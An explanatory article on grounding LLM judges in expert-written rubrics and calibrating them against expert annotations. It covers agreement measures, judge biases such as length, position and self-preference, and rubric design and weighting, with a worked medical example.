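# Grounding LLM judges in expert rubrics and calibrating them on a small set of expert annotations

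## What LLM judges, expert rubrics and annotation sets are

An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, prompted or trained to score the outputs of other systems. It receives a question, another system's answer and grading instructions, and returns a score or verdict, often with a written reason. Developers use LLM judges on research reports, essays, summaries and medical advice, where there are thousands of answers to grade and expert graders are slow and expensive. But the judge's grades can differ from the grades experts would give, and developers can't detect this until experts grade some of the same answers.

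One remedy starts with experts writing down their standard as a rubric and using it to score a small set of outputs, called the annotation set. Calibration means adjusting the judge, or the way people read its scores, so that the scores match the experts'.

### Why matching a reference answer fails

A program can check some outputs without a judge, for example by comparing a sum with the right answer or running a piece of code to see whether it works. According to *PReMISE* (2026), a paper on rubrics for LLM judges, no such check exists for writing, dialogue and safety, and the usual substitute is an automatic judge that works from a written rubric.

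Suppose a user tells a medical-information assistant that they take warfarin, a blood thinner, and asks whether they can take ibuprofen for a headache. A doctor's reference answer might be "Ibuprofen is not safe to take with warfarin." The reply "Ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin" contains seven of those eight words but is dangerous advice. A reply of "Choose paracetamol, since anti-inflammatories could make you bleed" would be good advice, even though it contains none of them.

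Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and short phrases that an output shares with a reference text. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, point out that such metrics often miss factual consistency, the development of an argument and whether the writer followed the instructions. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) makes the same criticism, especially about tasks that allow several perspectives. A longer reference answer would not help much, because good answers to an open question can differ in nearly every sentence.

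### Rubrics and their three forms

A rubric is a written scoring standard that sets out what a grader should assess and what earns each score. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) uses the education scholar Susan Brookhart's definition, in which a rubric combines "coherent sets of criteria" with descriptions of performance at each level. An expert rubric is one that specialists in the field wrote or approved. A dimension is one aspect of quality that the rubric scores separately, such as factual accuracy or safety. A criterion is a single checkable requirement within a dimension.

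Suppose the assistant answers the warfarin question like this: "Avoid ibuprofen, because together with warfarin it makes bleeding more likely. Paracetamol is usually the safer choice." The advice is right, but a doctor would also want a warning that a sudden, severe headache in someone on warfarin may be a bleed in the brain and needs emergency care. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, distinguishes three levels of detail at which a grader could score this answer.

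A holistic rubric gives an answer one overall score. The grader reads descriptions of five quality levels and might give the answer a 3. This is quick, but the 3 doesn't show whether, for example, the answer's warning was complete but its explanation was muddled.

An analytic rubric scores each dimension separately. The same answer might get 5 for factual accuracy, 5 for clarity and 2 for safety, so a reader can see that its weakness is safety.

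An atomic rubric breaks quality down into yes-or-no items:

- Does the answer advise against ibuprofen? Yes.
- Does it give bleeding as the reason? Yes.
- Does it say when a headache needs emergency care? No.

The simplest way to score such items is to calculate the share of yeses, as *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of chatbot conversations in Brazilian Portuguese, does. The warfarin answer would get 67 out of 100. Experts may well think the missing warning should lower the score more. *Xpertbench* (2026), ByteDance's benchmark of professional tasks, lets experts weight each item from 1 to 10. If they gave the warning a weight of 10 and the other two items 5 each, the answer would earn half the available points.

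Some rubrics combine these forms. In *Xpertbench*, experts assign each true-or-false item to a dimension, so the items together produce something like an analytic score. Chen and colleagues regard the holistic form as a precursor to true rubrics because it lists no separate criteria. Atomic items work best for checking facts and instruction-following, where a grader can decide whether a response meets a requirement without rating how fully it does so.

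A rubric's form seems to matter less than its content. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) tested judges with the same six hand-written checks in three layouts. The judge passed 95.8% of correct reports when the checks formed a yes-or-no list, 97.9% when they formed a paragraph, and 95.8% when it scored each check from 1 to 5. It caught every flawed report in all three layouts. When an automatically generated checklist replaced the hand-written checks, the judges passed between 0 and 4.2% of the correct reports. These results come from one set of reports, and presentation can matter elsewhere. Huynh and colleagues found that representative examples and added context raised agreement with human graders, while more complex criteria tended to lower it.

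### The origin in educational testing

Schools had inconsistent graders long before AI developers did. *What Is Old Is New Again*, a history of writing assessment, traces the rubric back to scales such as the one Milo Hillegas published in 1912. Hillegas ranked writing samples from nearly incomprehensible prose up to Jane Austen, and teachers placed their pupils' work on the scale by comparing it with the samples. By the 1920s, some scales scored different elements of writing separately.

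A later study, *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961), shows what happens without a shared standard. In it, 53 distinguished readers, including English teachers, scientists, lawyers and business executives, graded 300 papers by college freshmen on a nine-grade scale. Every paper received at least five different grades, and 94% received at least seven. The median correlation between two readers was .31, where 1 would mean that they ranked and spaced the papers identically. The readers fell into five "schools of thought" about good writing, and their grades also reflected considerable random variation and personal taste. Asking experts for their opinions therefore doesn't produce a standard unless they first agree on one.

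As a remedy, testing organisations settled on training graders with a common scoring guide and papers that already had scores. A well-documented example is the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a survey of US pupils' knowledge run by the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES). For each question, NCES provides 200 sample responses, which staff use to refine the scoring guide and choose training papers. According to NCES's *Training Packets*, the trainer reads out the guide's description of every score level, then takes the scorers through anchor papers, which illustrate the scale. The scorers then grade practice sets of 10 to 12 papers alone, and the trainer gives the correct scores afterwards and discusses them.

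Scorers of the more demanding questions then take a test. To pass, NCES's *Qualifying Sets* requires them to match the pre-assigned scores exactly on 90% of papers for two-point items, 80% for three-point items and 70% for items with four to six points. Those who fail get more training, score on probation or leave the team. According to *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021), a guide from the large US testing organisation ETS, many testing programmes call this a calibration test because it brings scorers into line with the rubric and with each other.

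An annotation set does all of these jobs for an LLM judge. It is a small collection of outputs that experts have scored with the rubric, ideally with a written reason (rationale) for each score. Some items can serve as anchor papers. Developers place these in the judge's prompt with the experts' scores and reasons, and they are then called exemplars. Developers use other items for practice, to find where the judge goes wrong. The held-out set, which they keep back from all tuning and use only to test the judge, corresponds to the qualifying papers. "Calibration" here means the whole effort to match expert scores. Machine-learning researchers often use the word more narrowly, for whether answers with a stated confidence of 70% are right 70% of the time.

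Research on LLM judges has borrowed methods from education as well as vocabulary. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) applies statistical models that testing researchers built for human examiners to LLM judges. These models separate a rater's severity from the quality of the work and the difficulty of the task.

In 1913 the school administrator Franklin Johnson complained that judging the content of pupils' writing with the Hillegas scale was "like using a yardstick to determine the weight of material". Graders can agree perfectly on a scale that measures the wrong thing. Likewise, an LLM judge's agreement with experts' scores is useful only to the extent that the rubric behind those scores measures the right thing.

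### Three decisions inside one grading prompt

Many developers begin with a one-line prompt such as "Rate this medical answer from 1 to 10," which leaves three decisions to the model.

If the prompt doesn't define a good answer, the judge has to decide whether a missing emergency warning is a minor flaw or a reason to fail the answer. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, judges that were given no criteria, and so weren't told to check for completeness, passed every correct report but also most of the reports that had missed a finding. Claude Opus passed 75% of the incomplete reports, Claude Haiku 83.3% and Claude Sonnet 100%.

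Another is rubric execution, which is how the standard applies to the output at hand. Experts may have written that an answer must say when to seek emergency care. Somebody still has to decide whether "see a doctor if it gets worse" is enough, and a judge's verdict may change with the wording of the prompt or the order of the criteria.

A judge's scores also have to be interpreted on the experts' scale, since a 7 out of 10 from the judge may correspond to an expert's pass or fail. Huynh and colleagues note that LLM judges often use a narrower range of scores than human graders do, or score consistently higher or lower.

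Hong and colleagues built their scoring method, RULERS, around this separation. It first turns the human rubric into a fixed checklist. The judge then applies the checklist to each text and cites evidence for its decisions, and finally a small statistical model converts those decisions into a score on the human scale. They write the predicted score for a text *x* as

*ŷ* = *g*(*φ*(*x*; *B*))

where *B* is the fixed rubric, *φ* stands for the judge's findings when it applies *B* to *x*, and *g* is the conversion to the human scale. Developers fit *g* on expert-scored examples and then leave it alone.

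Expert rubrics and annotations help diagnose a judge's errors. When a judge gives 8 out of 10 to an answer that experts would fail, the rubric may lack a criterion, the judge may have misapplied one, or 8 may be a low score for that judge. Each problem needs a different fix, and they can't be distinguished when the judge has only a one-line prompt.

### A worked case: 50 medical answers

A hypothetical example illustrates the measures of agreement. An expert panel and an LLM judge each mark the same 50 answers from a medical-information assistant as pass or fail.

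| | Experts pass | Experts fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 30 | 7 | 37 |
| Judge fails | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Total | 33 | 17 | 50 |

The judge and the experts give the same verdict on 30 + 10 = 40 of the 50 answers, so raw agreement is 40/50 = 0.80. This would fall short of the 90% that NCES requires of human scorers on two-point items. Raw agreement also overstates the judge's skill, because the experts accepted 33 of the 50 answers, and a judge that passed every answer would therefore agree with them 66% of the time.

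Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce. The judge passes 37/50 = 0.74 of the answers and the experts pass 33/50 = 0.66. If the two sets of verdicts had nothing to do with each other, both would pass an answer with probability 0.74 × 0.66 = 0.488, and both would fail it with probability 0.26 × 0.34 = 0.088. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.577. Then

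kappa = (0.80 − 0.577) / (1 − 0.577) = 0.53

A score of 0.53 puts the judge's agreement a little over halfway between chance and perfect. A judge that passed every answer would score 0. The 0.53 is a rough estimate because it comes from only 50 answers.

Kappa does not show which way the errors run. For that, developers need two more figures. Sensitivity is the share of truly acceptable answers that the judge passes, taking the experts' verdict as the truth: 30/33, or 0.91. Specificity is the share of truly unacceptable answers that it fails: 10/17, or 0.59. This judge rarely rejects good advice, but it lets through 7 of the 17 answers that the experts would have stopped, and in medicine that is probably the worse mistake. (Someone who thinks of the judge as a detector of bad answers would swap the two names, so it pays to state which verdict counts as positive.)

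Scores with more than two levels need other measures, such as quadratic weighted kappa. It also corrects for chance, but it penalises each disagreement by the square of the gap between the scores, so on a 1-to-5 scale a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. With only pass and fail, it gives the same 0.53 as ordinary kappa.

Rank correlation measures how closely the judge's ordering of the outputs matches the experts', regardless of the scores themselves. A judge that scored every answer one point lower than the experts did would have a perfect rank correlation but never agree with them on a score. That wouldn't matter when comparing two assistants, but it would be a problem when using the scores to decide which answers reach patients.

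### The order of the procedure

The experts first write the rubric and fix its wording before any model applies it, because if it changed later, their own scores would be based on an outdated version. They then score the annotation set and record their reasons, and the developers set aside the held-out part. The developers use the rest to choose exemplars for the judge's prompt, revise its instructions where it disagrees with the experts, and fit a score mapping, a small statistical model that turns the judge's raw outputs into predicted expert scores. They run the judge on the held-out set only after finishing these steps, and calculate its kappa, sensitivity and specificity. They can then use the error rates to correct the results they report for the many answers that no expert has read.

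## How judges go wrong without an expert standard

In the 2023 paper that introduced the chatbot test MT-Bench, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues reported that LLM judges tend to favour longer answers and answers in a particular position. They also tested whether judges favour their own answers, but the evidence was inconclusive. Later studies found all three errors, along with several others, in newer judges. Developers can detect some of these errors by rerunning the judge or rearranging its prompt, but they can detect the others only by having experts score the same outputs.

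### Preference for longer answers

A longer answer often contains more of what the user needs, so a judge that favours length will often be right, but it is wrong to prefer the longer answer when the extra words add nothing.

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four language models summarise 200 science articles from the Guardian. Four judges picked the better summary in each pair. The longer summary won 74% of the pairs that the judges decided, although the winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. The researchers then made the models rewrite their summaries until each was about a tenth as long as its article. The average gap shrank to about one word, and the longer summary's share of wins fell to 57%. Some of the original 74% may have reflected real quality, since a longer summary has room for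 more facts.

Estimates of length bias vary widely. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and found almost no correlation between the difference in two answers' lengths and the verdict. The correlation was below 0.011 for every judge, compared with about 0.25 for the Guardian summaries before length control. They warn that they used only one prompt and one measure of length bias. The effect looks large in medicine, where Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places in a ranking of eight. The direction can also differ. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most judges favoured longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones. Developers therefore have to test the judge they plan to use, for example by adding filler to the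 warfarin answer and checking whether its score rises.

### Preference for a position in the prompt

Swapping two answers and asking the judge to compare them again tests for position bias, even when nobody knows which answer is better. If the judge picks the answer shown first both times, its verdicts contradict each other, and at least one is wrong.

Zarei and colleagues ran this test on their summaries after equalising the lengths. Swapping the order of the two summaries reversed the verdict on 24% of pairs for the most stable judge, GPT-OSS-120b, and on 53% for the least stable, DeepSeek-V3.1. The favoured summary was usually the one next to the article, whether the article came before or after the summaries. The researchers think position decides the verdict when a judge can't distinguish the two summaries. Their data support this only weakly, because the pairs with reversed verdicts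 were barely more similar than the rest. When they let the judges answer "equal" and had them assess each criterion before deciding, disagreement between the two orders fell by 44–65%.

Judges can show position bias even when they score one answer at a time. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that a judge choosing among five score descriptions is in effect answering a multiple-choice question. They rotated the descriptions so that each score appeared equally often in each position. An unbiased judge would then pick each position 20% of the time. Across four datasets, GPT-OSS-20B picked the first position 23–28% of the time, and Gemma-3-27B picked the last 25–31% of the time.

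### Preference for the judge's own style or family

A judge that ranks its own answer first may simply have written the best answer. Ansari and colleagues got around this by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models each answered 620 questions that practising US doctors had asked. The same eight models then acted as judges and ranked all eight answers to each question, in random order and without the writers' names. For each answer, the researchers calculated

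self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

Rank 1 is the best, so a positive result means that a model ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did. If the other judges ranked an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranked it third, the result is +1.

All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Showing the writers' names made the effect slightly smaller, so the judges were probably responding to something in the text, such as its style, rather than to the names. Koki Wataoka and colleagues had earlier linked self-preference to judges giving higher marks to text that is more predictable to them, as a model's own text usually is.

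Judges can favour their own answers even when a rubric consists of strict yes-or-no items. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested judges on requirements that a program can check, such as "no commas", so the right verdict on every item was known. When an answer failed a requirement, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it by mistake if they had written the answer themselves. Most judges also favoured other models from their own family. On HealthBench, a test of medical chat assistants with rubrics written by people, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. That figure is less certain because the researchers had no expert verdicts and used the majority vote of five judges instead.

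### Different verdicts on repeated runs

Language models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, a model always picks the most likely next word, so in theory the same prompt always produces the same verdict.

An LLM judge can give different verdicts on the same pair of answers. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark for chatbots, then repeated the run with the same judge version and settings, including a temperature of zero. The result changed on 21.2% of the prompts, for example from a win to a tie. The overall score moved by only about one point because most of the changes cancelled out. That inconsistency could be acceptable to a developer who wants to know which of two assistants is better, but not to one who uses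 each verdict to decide whether an answer reaches a patient.

Lowering the temperature makes verdicts more consistent, but some variation remains. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), going from temperature 1 to 0 cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The remaining changes probably come from the provider's servers, where tiny rounding differences can change a close decision. How often verdicts change also depends on the judge. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), verdicts at temperature zero varied on 0.13% of items for Claude Haiku and on 5–10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and on about 40% of close calls.

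### Sensitivity to the wording and order of criteria

A judge's verdicts change even when the same prompt is rerun, so a test of wording has to count only the changes beyond those in ordinary reruns. Yorke did this by varying the criteria, the output format and the task description. When one version of the prompt asked for a verdict without reasoning and left out several other instructions, the share of prompts with a changed result was 28.2 percentage points higher than in reruns, and the overall score fell by 4.09 points. When another version told the judge to put accuracy first, the share was 6.7 percentage points higher than in reruns, but the overall score hardly moved, so a developer who looked only at that score would have missed the effect.

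The order of the criteria can affect a judge's scores too. Xu and colleagues had six judges score stories and summaries on several criteria in one prompt, and moved each criterion up and down the list. In 58 of 60 tests, a criterion's position had a statistically significant effect on its score. The largest shift was 0.80 points on a five-point scale. Averaging over ten different orders of the score descriptions, instead of always using the same order, changed which answer ranked first on 15–41% of prompts.

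A rubric can introduce error because it adds text whose position in the prompt can affect scores. *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026) found that the order of the prompt's sections had almost no effect on scores without a rubric. When a rubric was included, the order had a small but detectable effect in 8 of 14 comparisons. Keeping the order fixed makes scores comparable with each other but doesn't ensure that they are correct.

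### Scores bunched in part of the scale

Some judges give nearly every output a similar score. In the study by Ansari and colleagues, judges scored each medical answer out of 25 and also ranked it. The best model's answers averaged 23.1 points and the worst model's 16.4, but their average ranks were much further apart, at 1.9 and 7.0 out of 8. A hospital with a pass mark of 15 would have passed all eight models on their average scores, including the one the judges usually ranked last or nearly last.

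The high marks could be right, since all eight models may have given acceptable answers. To find out, researchers would have to compare the spread of the judges' scores with that of doctors' scores on the same answers, but the doctors had not finished their review when the paper appeared.

Whole-number scores can also hide differences that the judge can detect. When Xu and colleagues raised the temperature of one judge, Qwen3.5-9B, and averaged its scores over several runs, the correlation with human ratings of stories rose from 0.22 to 0.31. A text on the border between 3 and 4 always got the same whole number at temperature zero, but could average 3.5 over several runs at a higher temperature.

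### Strictness and leniency: three judges against human experts

A judge can be perfectly consistent and still be too strict. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write research plans and wanted to know whether the plans had improved. Their paper, *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, contains one of the more detailed comparisons between a judge and experts.

The researchers recruited 25 machine-learning experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, and sampled 100 research goals. For each goal, three experts each had 45 minutes to assess one plan from the original model and one from the trained model. The experts said which plan they preferred, then marked whether each plan satisfied each item in a ten-item rubric. A language model had extracted the rubrics from published papers, but the experts rated 84% of the items as at least necessary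 for a good plan. Three LLM judges did the same two tasks, and the researchers compared their answers with the experts' majority vote.

| Judge | Same preferred plan as experts | Kappa for preferred plan | Confirmed experts' violations | Confirmed experts' satisfied items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 75.3% | 0.44 | 95–98% | 22–29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% | 0.27 | 89–91% | 46–49% |
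| Claude 4 Sonnet | 50.0% | 0.08 | 96–98% | 31–34% |
| Majority of the three | 69.2% | 0.30 | 97–98% | 32–35% |

(The ranges in the last two columns cover the two models' plans.)

On preferences, Claude's kappa was 0.08 with a margin of error of 0.16, so its agreement with the experts could be due to chance. Gemini agreed with them almost as often as GPT-5 did, but its kappa was much lower because both Gemini and the experts usually preferred the trained model's plan. The sample was small, and the margins of error for all three judges were wide, at 0.16 to 0.23.

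On the rubric items, all three judges were too strict. They nearly always caught the violations the experts saw, but they passed less than half of the items the experts considered satisfied. Specificity was therefore high and sensitivity low, the reverse of the judge in the 50-answer example, which passed too much. The high specificity is weak evidence of accuracy, because a judge that failed every item would score 100% on it. GPT-5 came closest to the experts in choosing between plans but was the strictest on individual items, so a judge that compares outputs fairly well can still be far off in deciding what is good enough.

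The experts and the judges had nearly the same instructions, so the instructions alone probably don't explain why they graded differently. An item counted as satisfied only if the relevant part of the plan met seven conditions: it had to cover what the item asked for, give specific details, justify its choices, have no overlooked flaws, avoid needless cost, raise no ethical problems and fit the rest of the plan. Goel and colleagues told the experts to be strict and to reject an item for any weakness, but the experts tended to accept an item if the plan addressed it at all, even imperfectly. The judges were given somewhat stricter instructions, to list the plan's weaknesses first and to be as strict as possible, which may account for part of the gap.

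It isn't clear that the judges were wrong, since they may well have followed the written conditions more closely than the experts did. The experts applied a different standard from the written one, and the researchers could see this only because they had the experts' scores for each item. They could then have changed either the rubric or the judges' instructions, depending on which standard they wanted.

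Judges also differ in severity, so their scores can't be compared with each other. On the full set of machine-learning goals, Gemini marked 35.6% of the rubric items as satisfied in the original model's plans, Claude 23.2% and GPT-5 18.1%.

### Random error and shared bias

Developers often run a judge several times and average the scores. Whether this helps depends on the kind of error. Suppose that on any one run a judge's score is

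*s* = *t* + *b* + *e*

where *t* is the score the experts would give, *b* is the judge's constant bias and *e* is a random error that averages zero and has standard deviation *σ*. If the random errors are independent, the expected squared error of an average over *k* runs is

*b*² + *σ*²/*k*

Averaging more runs reduces a judge's random error but not its bias. If a judge is one point too strict on average and its random error has a standard deviation of one point, a single run has an expected squared error of 2. Averaging ten runs reduces that to 1.1, but no number of runs will bring it below 1.

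For many judges, bias is a larger problem than inconsistency. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that nine of twelve judges met the usual reliability standard of 0.80 when scoring essays in a single run, and the other three needed only two runs. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7, which makes a judge's output more random, changed its severity by no more than 9 points on a 1,000-point scale. The paper concludes that "replication sharpens a biased estimate". Norman and colleagues found an extreme case in Qwen 3 8B, which had a repeatability of 0.992 out of 1 but chose one of the two positions about 69% of the time. A developer who checked only repeatability would have rated it among the best judges.

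Averaging over different judges removes more error, because one judge's leniency can offset another's strictness, but it doesn't remove a bias the judges share. When Pombal and colleagues let judges from five model families vote, self-preference fell but did not disappear. In the research-plan study, the majority vote of the three judges still confirmed only about a third of the items the experts considered satisfied, and its kappa on preferences was lower than GPT-5's alone. Agreement among judges is therefore weak evidence that they agree with experts.

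Shuffling the order of the score descriptions can turn some constant biases into random ones. A judge's preference for the first position affects every run in the same way if the order never changes. Changing the order each time makes that preference raise some scores and lower others, so averaging can cancel it. Xu and colleagues found that ten runs in the same order produced only 8% of the improvement in correlation with human ratings that ten balanced orders did. Judges with little position bias gained little, but for those that benefited, three different orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement and five gave about 85%.

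### What rubrics and expert annotations can fix

A rubric helps most when the judge doesn't know what the experts require, such as a warning about emergency care. It can also reduce the judge's preference for longer answers by giving credit for particular content and marking down padding. But it may instead strengthen that preference, because a longer answer has more chances to satisfy an item. When Goel and colleagues trained their model on rubric scores, its plans grew much longer, and they had to limit them to 750 words.

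Expert annotations are needed when a judge scores too strictly, too leniently or in too narrow a range. A more detailed rubric may bring the judge's scores closer to the experts', but it can't show whether they match. Annotations also show whether a judge's preference for longer answers is a mistake, since the experts may prefer them too.

Neither a rubric nor a set of annotations stops a judge from changing its verdict between runs or favouring an answer because of its position. Developers have to handle these errors by repeating close calls and swapping or shuffling the order of the options. Self-preference also persists, at 1.22 places with the rubric and 1.26 without it in the medical study. Expert scores on answers from several models can show how much a judge overrates its own, but it is simpler to choose a judge from a model family that wrote none of the answers.

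## Writing the rubric with experts

The benchmark *Xpertbench* is a well-documented case of experts writing rubrics on a large scale. It contains 1,346 tasks in seven fields, including finance, law and healthcare, each with its own rubric. ByteDance recruited researchers and practitioners with at least three years' experience and gave them an exam and a trial assignment. Those who passed could submit up to three tasks from their own work, each with a reference answer. One finance task is to compare the arms makers Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman for a credit-rating committee. Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro then drafted a rubric from the task and the reference answer, and experts turned the draft into the final criteria.

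### Choosing the dimensions

Experts can find the dimensions by asking what would make them reject an answer. Maloo (2026) took this approach in *KWBench* for 223 professional tasks. In one task, a model must draft an improvement plan for a difficult engineer who once sued an employer for wrongful termination. Such plans often include goals like taking part in code reviews, but this engineer could later argue in court that colleagues had refused to cooperate. The rubric therefore requires goals that the engineer can meet alone.

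Doctors who did the same for the medical assistant might list a dangerous drug recommendation, a missed emergency and an explanation the patient can't follow. The dimensions would then be factual accuracy, safety and clarity.

Some important requirements, such as the emergency warning in the warfarin case, don't appear in the user's question. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of research questions, has a separate category for unstated requirements, so that the people writing criteria had to think about them.

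*Xpertbench* labels criteria using 16 dimensions, which range from factual accuracy to novelty. Experts are more likely to notice that a dimension such as safety has no criteria if they choose the dimensions before writing the criteria, rather than labelling the criteria afterwards.

### Splitting dimensions into criteria

In *Xpertbench*, each criterion must test a single requirement, be something a grader can mark true or false, and name the specific content that the answer needs. One item in the finance rubric requires a ratio of new orders to sales of about 1.16 for Lockheed Martin, with a 2% margin of error. A grader can check this item much more easily than one such as "analyses the order book accurately".

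The criterion "Warns about bleeding and says when to seek emergency care" breaks the first rule. If an answer does only one of these, one grader may pass it and another fail it. Even *Xpertbench* has criteria like this. In its rubric for a dialogue between Confucius and Socrates, a single 10-point item covers the script's format, language, premise, historical accuracy and balance between the speakers. If that item is marked "false", the developers can't tell what went wrong.

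Rubric items that prohibit mistakes also need care. Three of the 13 items in the *Xpertbench* law example, worth 7 points each, prohibit mistakes such as confusing a pledge of unpaid invoices with a transfer of them. An empty answer makes none of these mistakes, so a judge that applied the items literally would give it 21 of the 91 points, or 23%. Sharma and colleagues avoid this by giving such mistakes negative weights, so an answer loses points for making one but gains nothing for avoiding it.

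The right number of criteria depends on the task. In a pilot for *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, short lists missed core content and long ones spread the score over minor details. Most cases needed 28 to 32 criteria. ByteDance says most *Xpertbench* tasks have 15 to 40, but the average is 17 and the finance example has 12.

### Describing what earns each score

A yes-or-no criterion still needs a description of what counts as a yes. For "says when a headache needs emergency care", the doctors could require the answer to name at least one warning sign, such as a sudden, severe headache, and to tell the user to seek emergency care.

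Scales with more levels need more of these descriptions. The Salamandra language model team tried to describe all five levels of a scale for each criterion, but for some criteria even human experts couldn't tell five levels apart, so the team used yes-or-no scoring for those (*Salamandra Technical Report*, 2025).

Fewer levels may also be easier for LLM judges. Sharma and colleagues compared yes-or-no grading with grading that added a middle grade for partly meeting a criterion. The judges' agreement with human graders, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.72–0.76 with two grades and 0.53–0.57 with three. Part of that drop is expected, because a third grade gives the judges and the humans more ways to disagree.

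### Setting weights

In *Xpertbench*, experts label each criterion Essential, Important or Optional and give it a weight from 1 to 10. The score is

*S* = Σ *wᵢxᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

where *wᵢ* is the weight of criterion *i*, and *xᵢ* is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose doctors give the three warfarin criteria weights of 10, 6 and 4, and the judge scores the earlier answer, which had no emergency warning:

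| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Advises against ibuprofen | 10 | Yes |
| Says when a headache needs emergency care | 6 | No |
| Gives bleeding as the reason | 4 | Yes |

*S* = (10 + 4) / (10 + 6 + 4) = 14/20 = 0.70

A reader who sees only the 0.70 might think this is a fairly good answer with a few small gaps. With equal weights the answer would have scored 0.67, so these weights slightly raise the score of an answer that omits a safety warning.

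Two answers can also get the same score for very different reasons. An answer that says only "Avoid ibuprofen" scores 10/20, or 0.50. Another answer might explain the bleeding risk and list the emergency signs, but conclude that a small dose of ibuprofen is fine. That answer would also score 0.50, although following it could lead to a serious bleed.

The more items a rubric has, the less a single failure lowers the score. In the finance example, seven items are worth 10 points and five are worth 7, so an answer that fails only one essential item keeps 95 of 105 points, or 90%. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 rubrics written by human experts. An answer that failed only its rubric's lowest-weighted core criterion would keep, on average, 95% of the score.

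To decide which criteria were core, they used a measure that the psychologist C. H. Lawshe published in 1975. Each member of a panel says whether a criterion is essential, and the content validity ratio is

CVR = (*n* − *N*/2) / (*N*/2)

where *n* of the *N* members say yes. If four of five doctors call the emergency warning essential, its ratio is (4 − 2.5)/2.5 = 0.6. If only two of them say the same about mentioning paracetamol, that criterion gets −0.2 and should normally have a smaller weight.

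In 10 of the 48 rubrics that Aich and colleagues could check this way, the less essential criteria tended to have larger weights. But GPT-5.5 played all five experts on their panel, so the mismatches could be the model's mistakes. A team with real experts should ask them instead of a model.

Experts may also use only part of the weight scale. In the five example rubrics from *Xpertbench*, all essential items have a weight of 10, important items 7 and optional items 2. All 13 items in the law example have a weight of 7, so its weighted score is the share of items met.

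The number of criteria in a dimension can accidentally change its influence on the score. If safety has two criteria and factual accuracy has eight, all with equal weights, safety makes up 20% of the score. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark of financial spreadsheets, gives each category a fixed share of the total, which is split among its criteria. If the doctors fixed safety at 50%, each safety criterion would count for 25%, and adding more accuracy criteria wouldn't change that.

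### Stopping other strengths from offsetting a serious failure

Larger weights alone can't guarantee that a dangerous answer gets a low score, because the answer can still earn points on other criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this "compensation". The table applies four scoring rules to the same warfarin answer, which meets the criteria worth 10 and 4 but has no emergency warning.

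| Scoring rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 14/20 | 0.70 |
| Extra penalty of 10 for omitting the warning | (14 − 10)/20 | 0.20 |
| Drug advice and warning count as one item worth 16 | 4/20 | 0.20 |
| Warning is mandatory | Any failure scores zero | 0 |

Penalties help a rubric score terrible answers lower than bad ones. In *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which tests how well AI systems summarise clinical evidence, an answer loses 6 points for a made-up citation, more than the 5 it earns for getting both the direction and the size of a treatment's effect right. But an answer can still offset a penalty by earning enough points elsewhere.

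A mandatory criterion prevents that. In the clinical benchmark *GAPS* (2025), any critical safety error sets the score to zero. Maloo uses five mandatory criteria per task, and an answer that fails any of them scores zero. An answer that meets all five scores

0.40 + 0.35*g* + 0.25*i*

where *g* and *i* are the shares of "good-to-have" and "ideal" criteria that it meets. The best of 16 models, Claude Opus 4.6, met all the mandatory criteria on only 27.9% of tasks. Answers that scored zero still met about half of the other criteria, so a weighted sum would have given them a fair amount of credit for polished work on the wrong problem.

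However, one mistake by the judge can also turn a good score into a zero. Suppose a judge recognises that an answer meets a criterion 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. A perfect answer would pass all five mandatory criteria with probability 0.95⁵ = 0.77, so almost a quarter of perfect answers would score zero. The judges that Goel and colleagues tested confirmed fewer than half of the items that experts considered satisfied. If a judge recognised met criteria 50% of the time, only about 3% of perfect answers would pass all five.

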